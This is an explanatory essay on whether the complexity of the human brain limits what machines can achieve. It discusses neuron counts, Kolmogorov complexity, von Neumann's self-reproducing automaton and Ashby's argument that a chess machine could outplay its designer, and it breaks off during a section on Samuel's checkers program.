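# Whether the complexity of the human brain limits what artificial systems could achieve

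## The question and what complexity means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do with their minds. Whether such machines could ever match or surpass people at all mental tasks has been disputed for as long as the field has existed. A common argument against it is that the human brain is too complex for any machine to equal. In CIO Australia's *How the human brain stands up against freaky, super smart machines* (2015), the neuroscientist and electrical engineer Alan Finkel calls the brain the most complex machine in the known universe. He cites its 100 billion nerve cells, each with 10,000 connections and each acting as a small processing unit rather than a simple switch. A columnist makes a milder argument in ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*. He doesn't object to trying to build artificial general intelligence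 (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, but he thinks its enthusiasts have a grossly oversimplified view of the brain. Stanford Medicine's *Can we get along?* also ranks the brain as the most complex, and notes that this ranking comes from human brains.

Even if the brain is extraordinarily complex, it doesn't follow that there is a limit on what machines can do. That conclusion needs another premise, and people supply at least three different ones.

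### Three claims

The *maker claim* is that nothing can build something more complex or more capable than itself. If that is right, people could at best build their equals.

The *replication claim* is that a machine must reproduce the brain's complexity to match its capability, and that this cannot be done. Landgrebe and Smith defend this claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer.

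The *ceiling claim* is that the human brain is at or near the limit of what any physical system can do. Ma and Guo (2026) make a narrower, related claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, where they estimate that the brain's energy efficiency has reached 79% of the physical maximum. But efficiency measures work done per unit of energy, so a less efficient machine with a big enough power supply could still do more work in total.

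Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. If builders can make their equals but never their superiors, the maker claim holds, but engineers might still reach human level with a design nothing like a brain, and physics might allow far better minds that nobody is in a position to build. If human-level capability requires a working copy of the brain, and copying one is infeasible, then human-level machines are out of reach. But simple things might still build more complicated ones in other cases, and a brain twice as good as ours might be physically possible and never have evolved. If the human brain is the best that matter can do, a less intelligent species could still build its own superiors, up to the human level, and could do it in silicon.

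In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, as Mordecki (2026) recounts in *Hostages*. None of Deep Blue's builders could have beaten him, and they didn't copy his brain to build a machine that could. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that playing chess largely reduces to brute-force search. So the maker claim (about capability) and the replication claim both fail for chess, but whether they fail for capability in general is a much bigger question.

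*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs, and an *emulation* if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes. The first half of the replication claim is, in effect, that only an emulation would be enough. One of the report's examples seems to support this. A language model trained on someone's diary can write in that person's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. This is a good reason to think that nobody can recover a particular person from their writings, but a much weaker reason to think that a machine must reproduce a brain's internal causes to do mathematics. If emulation did turn out to be necessary, it could take a long time to achieve.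 According to the report, no method has yet recorded single impulses from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Whether people can build something is also a separate question from whether physics permits it. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that a machine far more capable than people is possible in principle, but that its energy needs put it beyond present-day semiconductor technology.

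### Brains and artificial networks in figures

A neuron is a nerve cell that carries electrical signals. Neurons affect one another through junctions called synapses. A strong enough signal makes a synapse release molecules that help determine whether the next neuron passes the signal on. Much of this happens slowly and unreliably. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), neurons send signals about four times a second on average, although they could transmit the most information at around 250 times a second, and only about one in five signals arriving at a synapse makes it release molecules. The proposed explanation is that evolution favoured information sent per unit of energy over total information sent. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, yet it runs on only about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do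 more with less energy?*).

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the usual count of 86 billion neurons to a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71, and calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. Finkel's 100 billion is an older round number which, according to Goriely, became established in the literature around 1991 without any study to support it. The difference hardly matters for the arguments about machines, which depend on orders of magnitude.

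Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more. The brain has roughly 100 trillion ($10^{14}$) of them, and perhaps ten times that. Researchers have not agreed on how much computing all this amounts to, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports estimates from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, normally run on ordinary computer chips, that loosely resembles a network of neurons in the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the idea to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off and argued that networks of such devices could carry out simple calculations. In a typical modern network, each unit multiplies its inputs by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the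 sum, and passes its output to further units. The multipliers are most of the network's *parameters*, the numbers whose final values are set by training rather than by hand. To train a network, engineers feed it an example and measure how far the output is from the one they wanted. A program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves each one slightly, and goes on to the next example.

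Mordecki puts the largest current networks at $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ parameters, which is between 100 and 10,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. This common comparison is only weak evidence of what artificial systems could achieve, because a parameter is a single number, while a synapse is a living biochemical structure. Training these networks takes around $10^{13}$ words or word fragments and draws megawatts of power for months, whereas a person encounters perhaps a billion words by adulthood.

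### Three measures of complexity

In ordinary use, a complex system is one with many different parts that interact intricately. The simplest way to measure this is to count the parts and the connections, as Finkel does. But a higher count doesn't necessarily mean greater cognitive ability, as the African elephant shows. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, which the researchers suspect is linked to the trunk and to communication by very low sounds. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex. The researchers conclude that human cognitive ability correlates with the number of neurons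 in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

That may be right, but the same group had earlier proposed the combined count for cortex and cerebellum as the best guide, and the elephant's combined count is much higher. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) is more cautious, and finds the evidence that raw neuron counts drive cognitive performance ambiguous even among primates. Any count of parts also depends on which parts are counted, and it leaves out how they fit together.

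*Kolmogorov complexity* is a different sort of quantity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, define it as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given object and then stops. In symbols, for a string $x$ and a general-purpose computer $U$,

$$K(x) = \min \{\, \text{length}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

The choice of computer changes the answer by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, because a short translator program can make one machine run another's code.

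Take a billion decimal digits drawn at random. Almost certainly no program prints them that is much shorter than the list itself, which comes to about 3.3 billion bits. The proof is a matter of counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a description that saves more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one in a thousand saves more than ten. A billion digits of pi look just as disorderly, and yet a few lines of code produce them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes the point with a sender who wants to transmit the first ten billion digits. Codes based on the statistics of the digits save nothing, because every digit seems equally likely, but the sender can transmit the formula $4(1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac15 - \dots)$ and say how many digits to print. (That series converges so slowly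 that nobody could wait for the result. Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of running time, only of program length.)

So the random digits have enormous Kolmogorov complexity and the digits of pi have almost none, though neither list performs any function. *Measuring complexity* (2019) accordingly describes Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of randomness. A program is a description of whatever it prints, so a deterministic computer with no outside input cannot print anything whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the program's length. Under this definition of complexity, the maker claim is close to a theorem. But with a coin-tossing device attached, the same small machine can print useless strings of arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity.

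*Functional complexity* is how hard a system's input-output behaviour is to imitate. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* proposes an index of it for single neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the method. Researchers train an artificial network of fixed size to predict the voltage and outgoing pulses of a detailed computer model of a neuron from its inputs. They rate the neuron as more complex when the predictions are less accurate. The score depends on the kind of network used, and another kind might predict different cells poorly.

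This measure can give different results from the other two. A lump of granite has a vast number of atoms, and an exact description of their positions would also be vast, but its behavior is easy to predict. A good cipher's program may fill only a page or two, but its designers intend its output to be unpredictable to anyone without the key.

### Capability

Capability is how well a system performs across a range of tasks, regardless of how it works inside. Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known formal measure of it, which they describe as capturing "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations from an environment and sends back actions. The environment also returns a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their toy examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed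 and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are heavily biased, and a better agent will notice the bias and switch.

The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's expected total reward across every environment that a computer could in principle run, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment is simpler if it has lower Kolmogorov complexity, and each additional bit of complexity halves its weight. The score is meant to reward breadth. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. By Mordecki's account, language models now write and run programs and prove theorems, so they are far broader than Deep Blue was.

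Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is only "asymptotically computable" and not straightforward to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects justifying the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Changing the weighting could change how two agents rank. Researchers still use the measure as a reference point, for instance in Google DeepMind's 2026 report on superintelligence, *From AGI to ASI*.

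Under any choice of weights, the score measures an agent's results, not its internal complexity. Legg and Hutter's formalism defines an agent only as a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action. They deliberately leave open what produces those actions, which could be an algorithm or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Kolmogorov complexity enters the score only as a property of the tasks, and no term goes up because an agent has more parts or a longer description. Some internal complexity is surely necessary, since a system with three parts will not play good chess. But inferring capability from complexity, or the reverse, requires evidence that connects what is inside a system to its results.

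### Which case tests which claim

Four cases bear on the maker claim. The mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine tests the claim as it applies to complexity, and the chess player imagined by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby tests it as it applies to capability. The evolution of the human brain from simple cells tests whether both can grow without a designer. Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, tests the same thing, and researchers can inspect every step.

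The replication claim depends partly on how much there is to replicate, which measurements of human neurons help establish, and partly on whether anyone has shown that replication is impossible. Two published arguments against human-level AI are attempts to show this. The ceiling claim is about physics, and it can be tested by comparing brains and computers with the physical limits on both.

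## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine: can a machine build something more complex than itself?

In September 1948, John von Neumann gave a lecture in Pasadena, California, comparing computers with living organisms, both of which he called *automata*. Towards the end, he turned to automata that build other automata and set out the maker claim in its most plausible form. If an automaton A can produce another, B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as he put it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A must also contain the machinery that reads this description and acts on it. So A contains all of B and more, and each machine in a line of machines should be simpler than its maker.

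Von Neumann returned to the problem in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He said that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, but that organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves. Over long periods, organisms have even had descendants so vastly more complicated than their ancestors that the earlier organism could not have contained a description of the later one. He observed that anyone can take either view within a minute and find it obvious, although the two views contradict each other.

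Von Neumann proposed that a machine below some minimum level of what he called "complication" can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build its equals or superiors, and the process can become explosive. He thought a crude count of parts would be enough to show the effect. He guessed that with one or two dozen kinds of simple parts the threshold would be "in the millions", but admitted he had no good estimate. He also gave "complication" a second meaning, the potential to do things, which is closer to capability than to complexity.

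Von Neumann argued that a machine above a certain threshold of complexity could build machines more complex than itself. A single such machine would refute the claim that nothing can make something more complex than itself. He didn't prove that machines below the threshold can build only simpler ones, writing that this was "probably" the case.

### The design

Von Neumann imagined a large container with an unlimited supply of elementary parts floating in it. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when a signal reaches it, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. A machine in the container catches passing parts, tests them to identify them, and assembles them. Von Neumann warned that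 the choice of parts can leave nothing to explain, as it would if one of the parts were a whole living organism.

Von Neumann took the main idea from Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can imitate any other, including machines far larger than itself. It can do this because it reads a description of the larger machine from a tape and follows it step by step, much as a person with a dictionary and a grammar can work through a text in a foreign language. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would output other machines instead of symbols, as Turing's did.

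$\phi(X)$ denotes a tape that describes a machine $X$. In the container, the tape is a chain of girders, where a side-piece stands for 1 and a missing side-piece stands for 0. The design has three components.

The *constructor* A takes a tape $\phi(X)$ and builds $X$ from the floating parts, using up the tape. The *copier* B turns a tape into two identical tapes, working along the chain link by link. The *controller* C switches the other two on and off. It first starts B, which duplicates the tape. Then it starts A, which builds $X$ from one of the duplicates. Finally, it fastens the other duplicate to $X$ and releases the pair.

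As von Neumann pointed out, nothing so far contradicts the maker claim. A builds $X$ only when given a description of $X$, which on any reasonable view is as complex as $X$. B only copies a tape, and two copies of a thing are no more complex than one.

Now let the tape describe the three components themselves. Call them together $M = A + B + C$. The process runs as follows:

$$M + \phi(M) \;\to\; M + \phi(M) + \phi(M) \;\to\; M + \big[M + \phi(M)\big].$$

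The machine in square brackets is the offspring, and it is identical to the original parent. The parent has now lost its tape, but Burks noted that it can keep a copy if B makes three instead of two. The three components can reproduce together, although none can do so alone and C has no creative ability at all.

The tape $\phi(M)$ describes the machine's body but not the tape itself. If it had to describe everything in the offspring, including the offspring's tape, it would have to contain a description of a tape that contains a description of a tape, and so on without end. It would also be too long. In a later version of the design, which von Neumann laid out on a grid of cells, the description of a rectangle of $n$ cells takes up at least $2n + 12$ cells, so it can't fit inside that rectangle. His machine avoids the regress by using the same tape twice. A reads it as instructions and builds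 a body, while B copies it without interpreting it. A copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length. The definition isn't circular, because A, B and C are fully specified before anyone chooses $X$.

Von Neumann gave two reasons why the machine uses a tape instead of copying itself directly. The first, from 1949, was practical. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already copied, whereas a tape is a simple line. He gave a deeper reason in a manuscript from 1952 and 1953. A machine has to probe whatever it copies, and probing an active machine may set it off and change it, but a tape is passive and can be read without this risk.

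Living cells use their DNA in much the same way, reading it to build proteins and copying it for their daughter cells. Five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann compared his tape to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material. He added that a real gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete description.

### An extra machine on the tape

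So far the machine has only made its equal. To get further, add the description of another machine, F, to the tape. F can be anything that the parts allow, including something much larger than $M$. The parent itself still consists only of $M$ and a tape:

$$M + \phi(M+F) \;\to\; M + \big[M + F + \phi(M+F)\big].$$

The offspring has every kind of component its parent had, the same tape, and F as well, so by a count of parts the machine has built something more complex than itself. If F is a calculator or a crane, the offspring can also do something its parent could not. Later generations are the same as this offspring, because $M + F$ with the tape $\phi(M+F)$ reproduces itself exactly. In the 1948 version, each generation builds F as a separate by-product alongside its offspring, which von Neumann compared to a gene that reproduces and also causes an enzyme to be produced.

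Suppose one element changes at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce. If it is in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the machine will have offspring, but they will normally be sterile. If the change turns the tape's description of F into a description of a slightly different machine, F′, the constructor builds F′ and the copier copies the altered tape. The offspring and all its descendants then have F′ in place of F. Damage to F in the parent's body is not inherited, because the constructor builds only from the tape.

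Such a mutation could make F′ larger or more useful than F. A series of them could in principle lead from a machine with no F to one with an F of any size, without changing A, B or C.

### How much a closed machine can add to its description

One objection is that the parent built a more complex offspring only because somebody had already written the description of F on its tape. Von Neumann acknowledged this, saying that it isn't puzzling for a fixed machine to build larger ones, since the instructions supply the product's greater complexity. If the tape counts as part of the parent, the parent already held all the information in its offspring.

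Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, makes the objection exact. Take a closed, deterministic world: a grid of cells, a fixed rule $R$ that updates the whole grid at each step, and a starting pattern $x_0$ that contains the machine and its tape. Nothing comes in from outside. Call the pattern after $t$ steps $x_t$. One way to print $x_t$ is to write a program that contains a description of $x_0$ and $R$, the number $t$, and a loop that applies $R$ to the pattern $t$ times. The loop is the same short piece of code whatever $t$ is, so its length is a constant $c$. The shortest program for $x_t$ cannot be longer than this one, which gives

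$$K(x_t) \;\le\; K(x_0, R) + K(t) + c.$$

Writing down a whole number $t$ takes about $\log_2 t$ binary digits, plus far fewer to mark where the number ends. So after $t$ steps the pattern can have only about $\log_2 t$ more bits of Kolmogorov complexity than the world had at the start.

The offspring is only one part of the pattern, so a program that prints the offspring alone must also give its position. This adds little to the program's length. On a grid where influence spreads by at most one cell per step, anything the parent has built after $t$ steps lies within $t$ cells of it, so the position takes a few more numbers of roughly $\log_2 t$ binary digits each. The physicist Wojciech Zurek found the same slow growth in physical systems that start in a simple state and follow a simple rule. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) explains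 that describing such a system at time $t$ essentially amounts to describing $t$.

A billion steps allow about 30 extra bits, and a billion billion allow about 60. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) uses an estimate that the universe has made $10^{123}$ computational steps since the Big Bang, and calculates that a deterministic system would have generated about 400 bits in that time, or fifty typed characters in a standard encoding. The limit is lower for some systems. If one can compute from a system's description when it will settle into a final state, the program can work out $t$ instead of storing it. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) therefore concludes that such a final state cannot be much more complex than the system itself.

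Chaotic systems are hard to predict, but they also create no information beyond the logarithmic allowance. Vitányi's *Algorithmic Chaos* describes deterministic systems in which an arbitrarily small error in the initial data can grow exponentially until it covers the full range of possible values. The weather is the usual example. Such a system magnifies differences that were already present in the far decimal places of its starting state, and an exact description of that state would have to include those decimals.

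So the tape can gain much new information only from outside, either by chance or from the environment. Chance can add a surprising amount. The first working version of von Neumann's machine needs a tape of 145,315 cells, and changing one cell at random adds about 17 bits, the amount needed to specify which cell changed. Running the machine for a thousand generations rather than one raises $\log_2 t$ by only about 10, whereas one random change per generation over the same period would add more than 8,000 bits, if the machine survived them all. Most such changes would be useless or fatal, and they become valuable only if something keeps the good ones, as selection does in Ashby's chess player.

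The logarithmic bound, which lets a system exceed its own complexity by no more than a few dozen bits, doesn't support the maker claim, because it applies to closed systems and builders take in information from outside. An engineer reads, measures things and watches prototypes fail. Von Neumann mentioned $10^{15}$ bits as a figure for the impressions a person takes in over a lifetime, although he put little faith in it. A machine with a camera takes in information too, and a language model's training data comes from outside the program that trains it. Counting the builders and their whole environment as one closed system wouldn't support the claim either, because the builders would be only a small part of that system, and information could reach their products from the rest of it.

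A second reason would hold even for a builder in a sealed box. People who call the brain complex mean that it has a vast number of interacting parts, not that its Kolmogorov complexity is high, and a short program can produce a structure with that many parts. For example, a short program can start from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and work backwards, recording the best move in each position. The table it fills in can run to trillions of entries, and anyone who looks up moves in it will play those endings perfectly, which no grandmaster can do. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is still tiny, like that of the digits of pi, because a short program generates all of it.

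Von Neumann's constructor can do something similar. His own tapes list a machine cell by cell, so they are always longer than what they describe. But Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), points out that the constructor can build a Turing machine and then work with it to produce any recursive structure, meaning any structure a computer program can specify. A short tape holding a compact program could therefore produce an enormous working machine.

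One could choose a measure that counts this extra work. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* discusses Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A computation of a million billion steps then adds only about 50 bits. That is tiny next to a table with trillions of entries, so this measure also fails to track the number of working parts.

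### Self-copying or the growth of complexity?

Many readers took von Neumann's result to be that a machine can copy itself, but his design is far larger than that aim would require. A growing crystal copies itself in a naive sense, and von Neumann excluded crystals only by requiring that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on mutations. In 1984 Christopher Langton published a loop of 86 cells that replicates on a grid, which *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) describes as probably his most famous work on such systems. John Byl reduced a similar loop to 12 cells in 1989. A threshold "in the millions" looks badly wrong next to a 12-cell replicator, even allowing for the difference between a cell on a grid and a part in a container.

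Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann was trying to work out how machines could give rise to more complex machines, and that self-reproduction was only part of the solution. This alternative reading would explain the size of the design. Because A can build anything that a tape can describe, an unlimited family of machines can share the same A, B and C and differ only in F. Every member of the family reproduces, and changes to the tape lead from simple members to complicated ones. A 12-cell loop belongs to no such family because it can build hardly anything except another loop.

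The texts mostly support McMullin. Von Neumann introduced self-reproduction in 1948 under the heading of "complication", and in 1949 he called what organisms do "one degree better than self-reproduction". The fourth of five questions in his manuscript of 1952 and 1953 is whether a machine can construct another exactly like itself, and the fifth is whether construction can progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated ones. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* gives the same account of his aim, and *From Idea to Reality* adds that he saw self-reproduction and evolution as means of producing complex automata that could solve real problems.

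Von Neumann never properly answered the fifth question. He thought it needed a clearer definition, particularly of what makes one automaton more efficient than another. He briefly suggested two routes to an answer. A machine could contain devices that rewrite the F part of its tape in response to outside stimuli, so that its descendants would inherit the effects of its experience. Machines that ran into each other on the grid would also come into conflict, which might allow a form of natural selection. Both suggestions bring in information from outside the machine, as the bound requires.

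So the result doesn't show that machines will grow more complex, but it does defeat the maker claim by removing a supposed logical barrier. Before it, someone could have argued that evolution's record of rising complexity proved that organisms could not be machines. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, drew the lesson for biology that evolution can make a more complex organism by modifying and extending the genetic instructions, without redesigning the cell's basic machinery.

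### Running the machine

Von Neumann worked out only part of the design in detail. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam had suggested replacing the container of floating parts with a *cellular automaton*, an endless grid of identical square cells that all change state together according to one fixed rule. In von Neumann's version, each cell has 29 possible states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He put the manuscript aside in 1953 and died in 1957, and Burks completed the design for the 1966 book. The machine was too large for any computer of the time to run. A 1955 estimate put it and its tape at about 200,000 cells.

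Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili built the first working version in 1994. They added three states to the original 29 so that two signals could cross, which let them make the machine much smaller. The body has 6,329 cells, and the body and tape together have about 152,000. But in Pesavento's published demonstration, the tape described only a small loop of signal-carrying cells. The machine spent the first 322,390 steps positioning, measuring and copying the tape. It then built the loop, sent it a start signal, and stopped after 449,127 steps.

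He didn't run full self-reproduction because it would have taken too long. The machine has to reach along its tape for every bit, which takes longer the further away the bit is. A complete copy needs about 63 billion steps, or two years at a thousand steps per second. Since 2008 people have been able to watch the whole process in minutes on an ordinary computer with Golly, a free program that saves time by reusing results for patterns it has already worked out. Golly also comes with a complete self-replicating machine that runs under von Neumann's original 29-state rule, so the three extra states were convenient but not necessary.

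These programs leave no doubt that the design works, but they don't show complexity growing over generations. Each run is closed and deterministic, and the offspring is a duplicate of its parent. Random changes wouldn't help much, because almost any disturbance wrecks the machine. Pesavento wrote that its rigid determinism and lack of fault tolerance make it a poor model of living beings. *From Idea to Reality* also notes that the design doesn't provide for fuel or self-maintenance, both of which a physical version would need.

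Hasegawa, at Dublin City University, tried the architecture in Avida, a computer world where programs do mutate and compete. The self-reproducing programs began with von Neumann's division between a description and the machinery that reads it, but they lost it surprisingly easily and degenerated into programs that copied themselves directly. This was one implementation in one artificial world. Still, it is a reason not to read too much into the design, because an architecture that would allow unlimited growth later can disappear if a cruder way of copying works well enough now.

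## Ashby's chess player: can a machine become better than its designer?

Von Neumann's constructor can build something more complex than itself, but that doesn't show whether a builder can make something more capable than itself. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took up the second question in 1952, using chess as his test case. He published an article called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* and presented the problem that March at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics that brought engineers and mathematicians together with biologists and social scientists. The session's transcript is titled *Mechanical Chess Player*.

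Ashby excluded a machine that wins by brute calculation, because such a win would show only that the designer had built a faster version of a method he already understood. If the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine must stop at three as well, so it can outplay him only if it evaluates the resulting positions better. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov would not have counted by this standard, because so much of the machine's strength came from calculation.

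Calculation aside, the claim that a machine can't be better than its designer looks strong. Somebody has to write the machine's rules for judging positions, and a designer who knew better rules than his own would play by them himself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* concedes that if the programmer explicitly specifies all the good moves, the computer can be no better than its designer.

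### Random rules

Ashby's solution was to have the machine find its own rules for judging positions, rather than have the designer write them. The machine draws a set of rules from a random source and plays with them, keeping them if it wins and replacing them with another random set if it loses. Most random rules will be absurd, such as one that gives a high value to knights in the corner, and the machine will soon lose with them and discard them. After enough games it is left with rules that win. The designer must be able to recognise checkmate but need not know what makes a position strong.

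Ashby thought the random source freed the machine from its designer's limits. Any rule the designer writes has to come from his own understanding of chess. A random source isn't restricted in this way, so it will eventually produce rules he would never have thought of, some of them better than his. Ashby saw the same process in natural selection.

Julian Bigelow, who had been chief engineer on von Neumann's computer at Princeton, and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected from the audience that randomness adds no information. They argued that a machine that went through the possible rules in a systematic order would do just as well.

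An example shows how far they were right. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ possible rules, a little over a million, and one of them is the best. Picking it out takes

$$\log_2 2^{20} = 20 \text{ bits}$$

of selection. The random source provides none of these bits, because it proposes bad rules as readily as good ones, and a systematic list provides none either. They have to come from the results of games. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so the machine needs at least 20 games.

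The machine can manage with 20 games only if each result eliminates half of the remaining rules. Testing rules one at a time takes far more games. If only the best rule can beat a certain opponent, each early loss eliminates one candidate in a million and supplies little more than a millionth of a bit. A systematic search then takes about 524,000 games on average, and a random search that can repeat itself takes about 1,049,000. If 1,024 of the rules are good enough, both methods take about 1,000 games on average. Luck also makes each result less informative. If the better of two rules beats the other in only 55% of games, a result supplies about 0.007 bits, and 20 bits take nearly 2,800 games.

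So Bigelow and Wiesner were right about randomness, but Ashby's conclusion holds without it. He mistakenly attributed the machine's improvement to the random source instead of the testing. A machine that works through a list of rules also reaches ones its designer never considered, and it learns from the results which ones win.

The designer's limits can still restrict the machine, because somebody has to define the set of possible rules. If the language for writing rules has no way to refer to pawn structure, neither random nor systematic search will find a rule about it.

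A machine that practises only against itself takes in no information from outside. Like the table of chess endings, the rule it finds has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could play a tournament among the million rules and print the winner. But nobody knows which rule will win until the games have been played, and a designer could not work it out by hand in a lifetime, so the tournament still supplies skill that the designer lacks.

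### The intelligence amplifier

Ashby gave a more general version of the argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* of his collected writings, *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). He treats solving any problem as selecting the right answer from all possible answers. Producing the possibilities is easy. The equation $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ has 13 symbols in his notation, and if each could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if each collision is read as a left or right turn, produce this sequence over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2, until some mathematical experience led the child to stop writing false versions.

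Ashby then responds to a critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He suggests that medieval engineers must often have said that no machine could do more work than a man put into it. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running. The process conserves energy in both its stages, but the energy in the second stage comes from the coal, not the stoker's muscles.

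Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Similarly, a designer who specifies a machine that tries to win at chess makes a small selection, and the machine can then make a much larger one.

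The analogy also shows that the amplifier needs an outside source. The secretary's extra bits come from a directory that somebody else compiled, just as the stoker's extra energy comes from coal. A chess machine has no directory of good rules, so it has to get its extra bits by playing.

Ashby's general design couples a system $X$, which contains the problem, to a tester $S$, which comes to rest only when $X$ has the property the designer wants. Until then, $S$ keeps sending random disturbances into $X$. If the combined system ever settles permanently, $X$ must have the desired property, because otherwise $S$ would still be disturbing it. Ashby proves this, but the theorem doesn't establish that the system will settle or how long settling would take.

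Ashby had already built a small example, the homeostat, made of four interacting boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. Whenever the needles did not stay stable in their central positions, the machine changed its internal settings, using about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers. He had not worked out in advance which combinations would succeed.

The main practical difficulty is time, since the number of combinations to search can grow exponentially with the number of things to decide. Ashby's chess illustration is mistaken. He supposes that each side has ten men with six moves apiece, and calculates that looking two moves ahead for both sides would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. This assumes that all ten men move at once. In chess only one man moves per turn, which leaves about 60 choices each turn and $60^4$, or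 13 million, possibilities in all, which the same machine could search in 13 seconds.

The difficulty is real for other problems, though, and Ashby's best answer is to choose each component of a solution separately. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 options each, there are $100^{1000}$ combinations, too many for any machine to search. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which would take little more than a day at one per second. Prior knowledge helps too. In a small example of Ashby's, knowing roughly how the solutions are arranged cuts the average number of trials from 3.6 to 2.4. But he warned that chess offers few such shortcuts, because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

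### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was already running an experiment much like the one Ashby had proposed. He completed his first learning program for checkers in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a version that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted terms, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. It learned on its own which to use, how much weight to give each, and whether each should count for or against a position.

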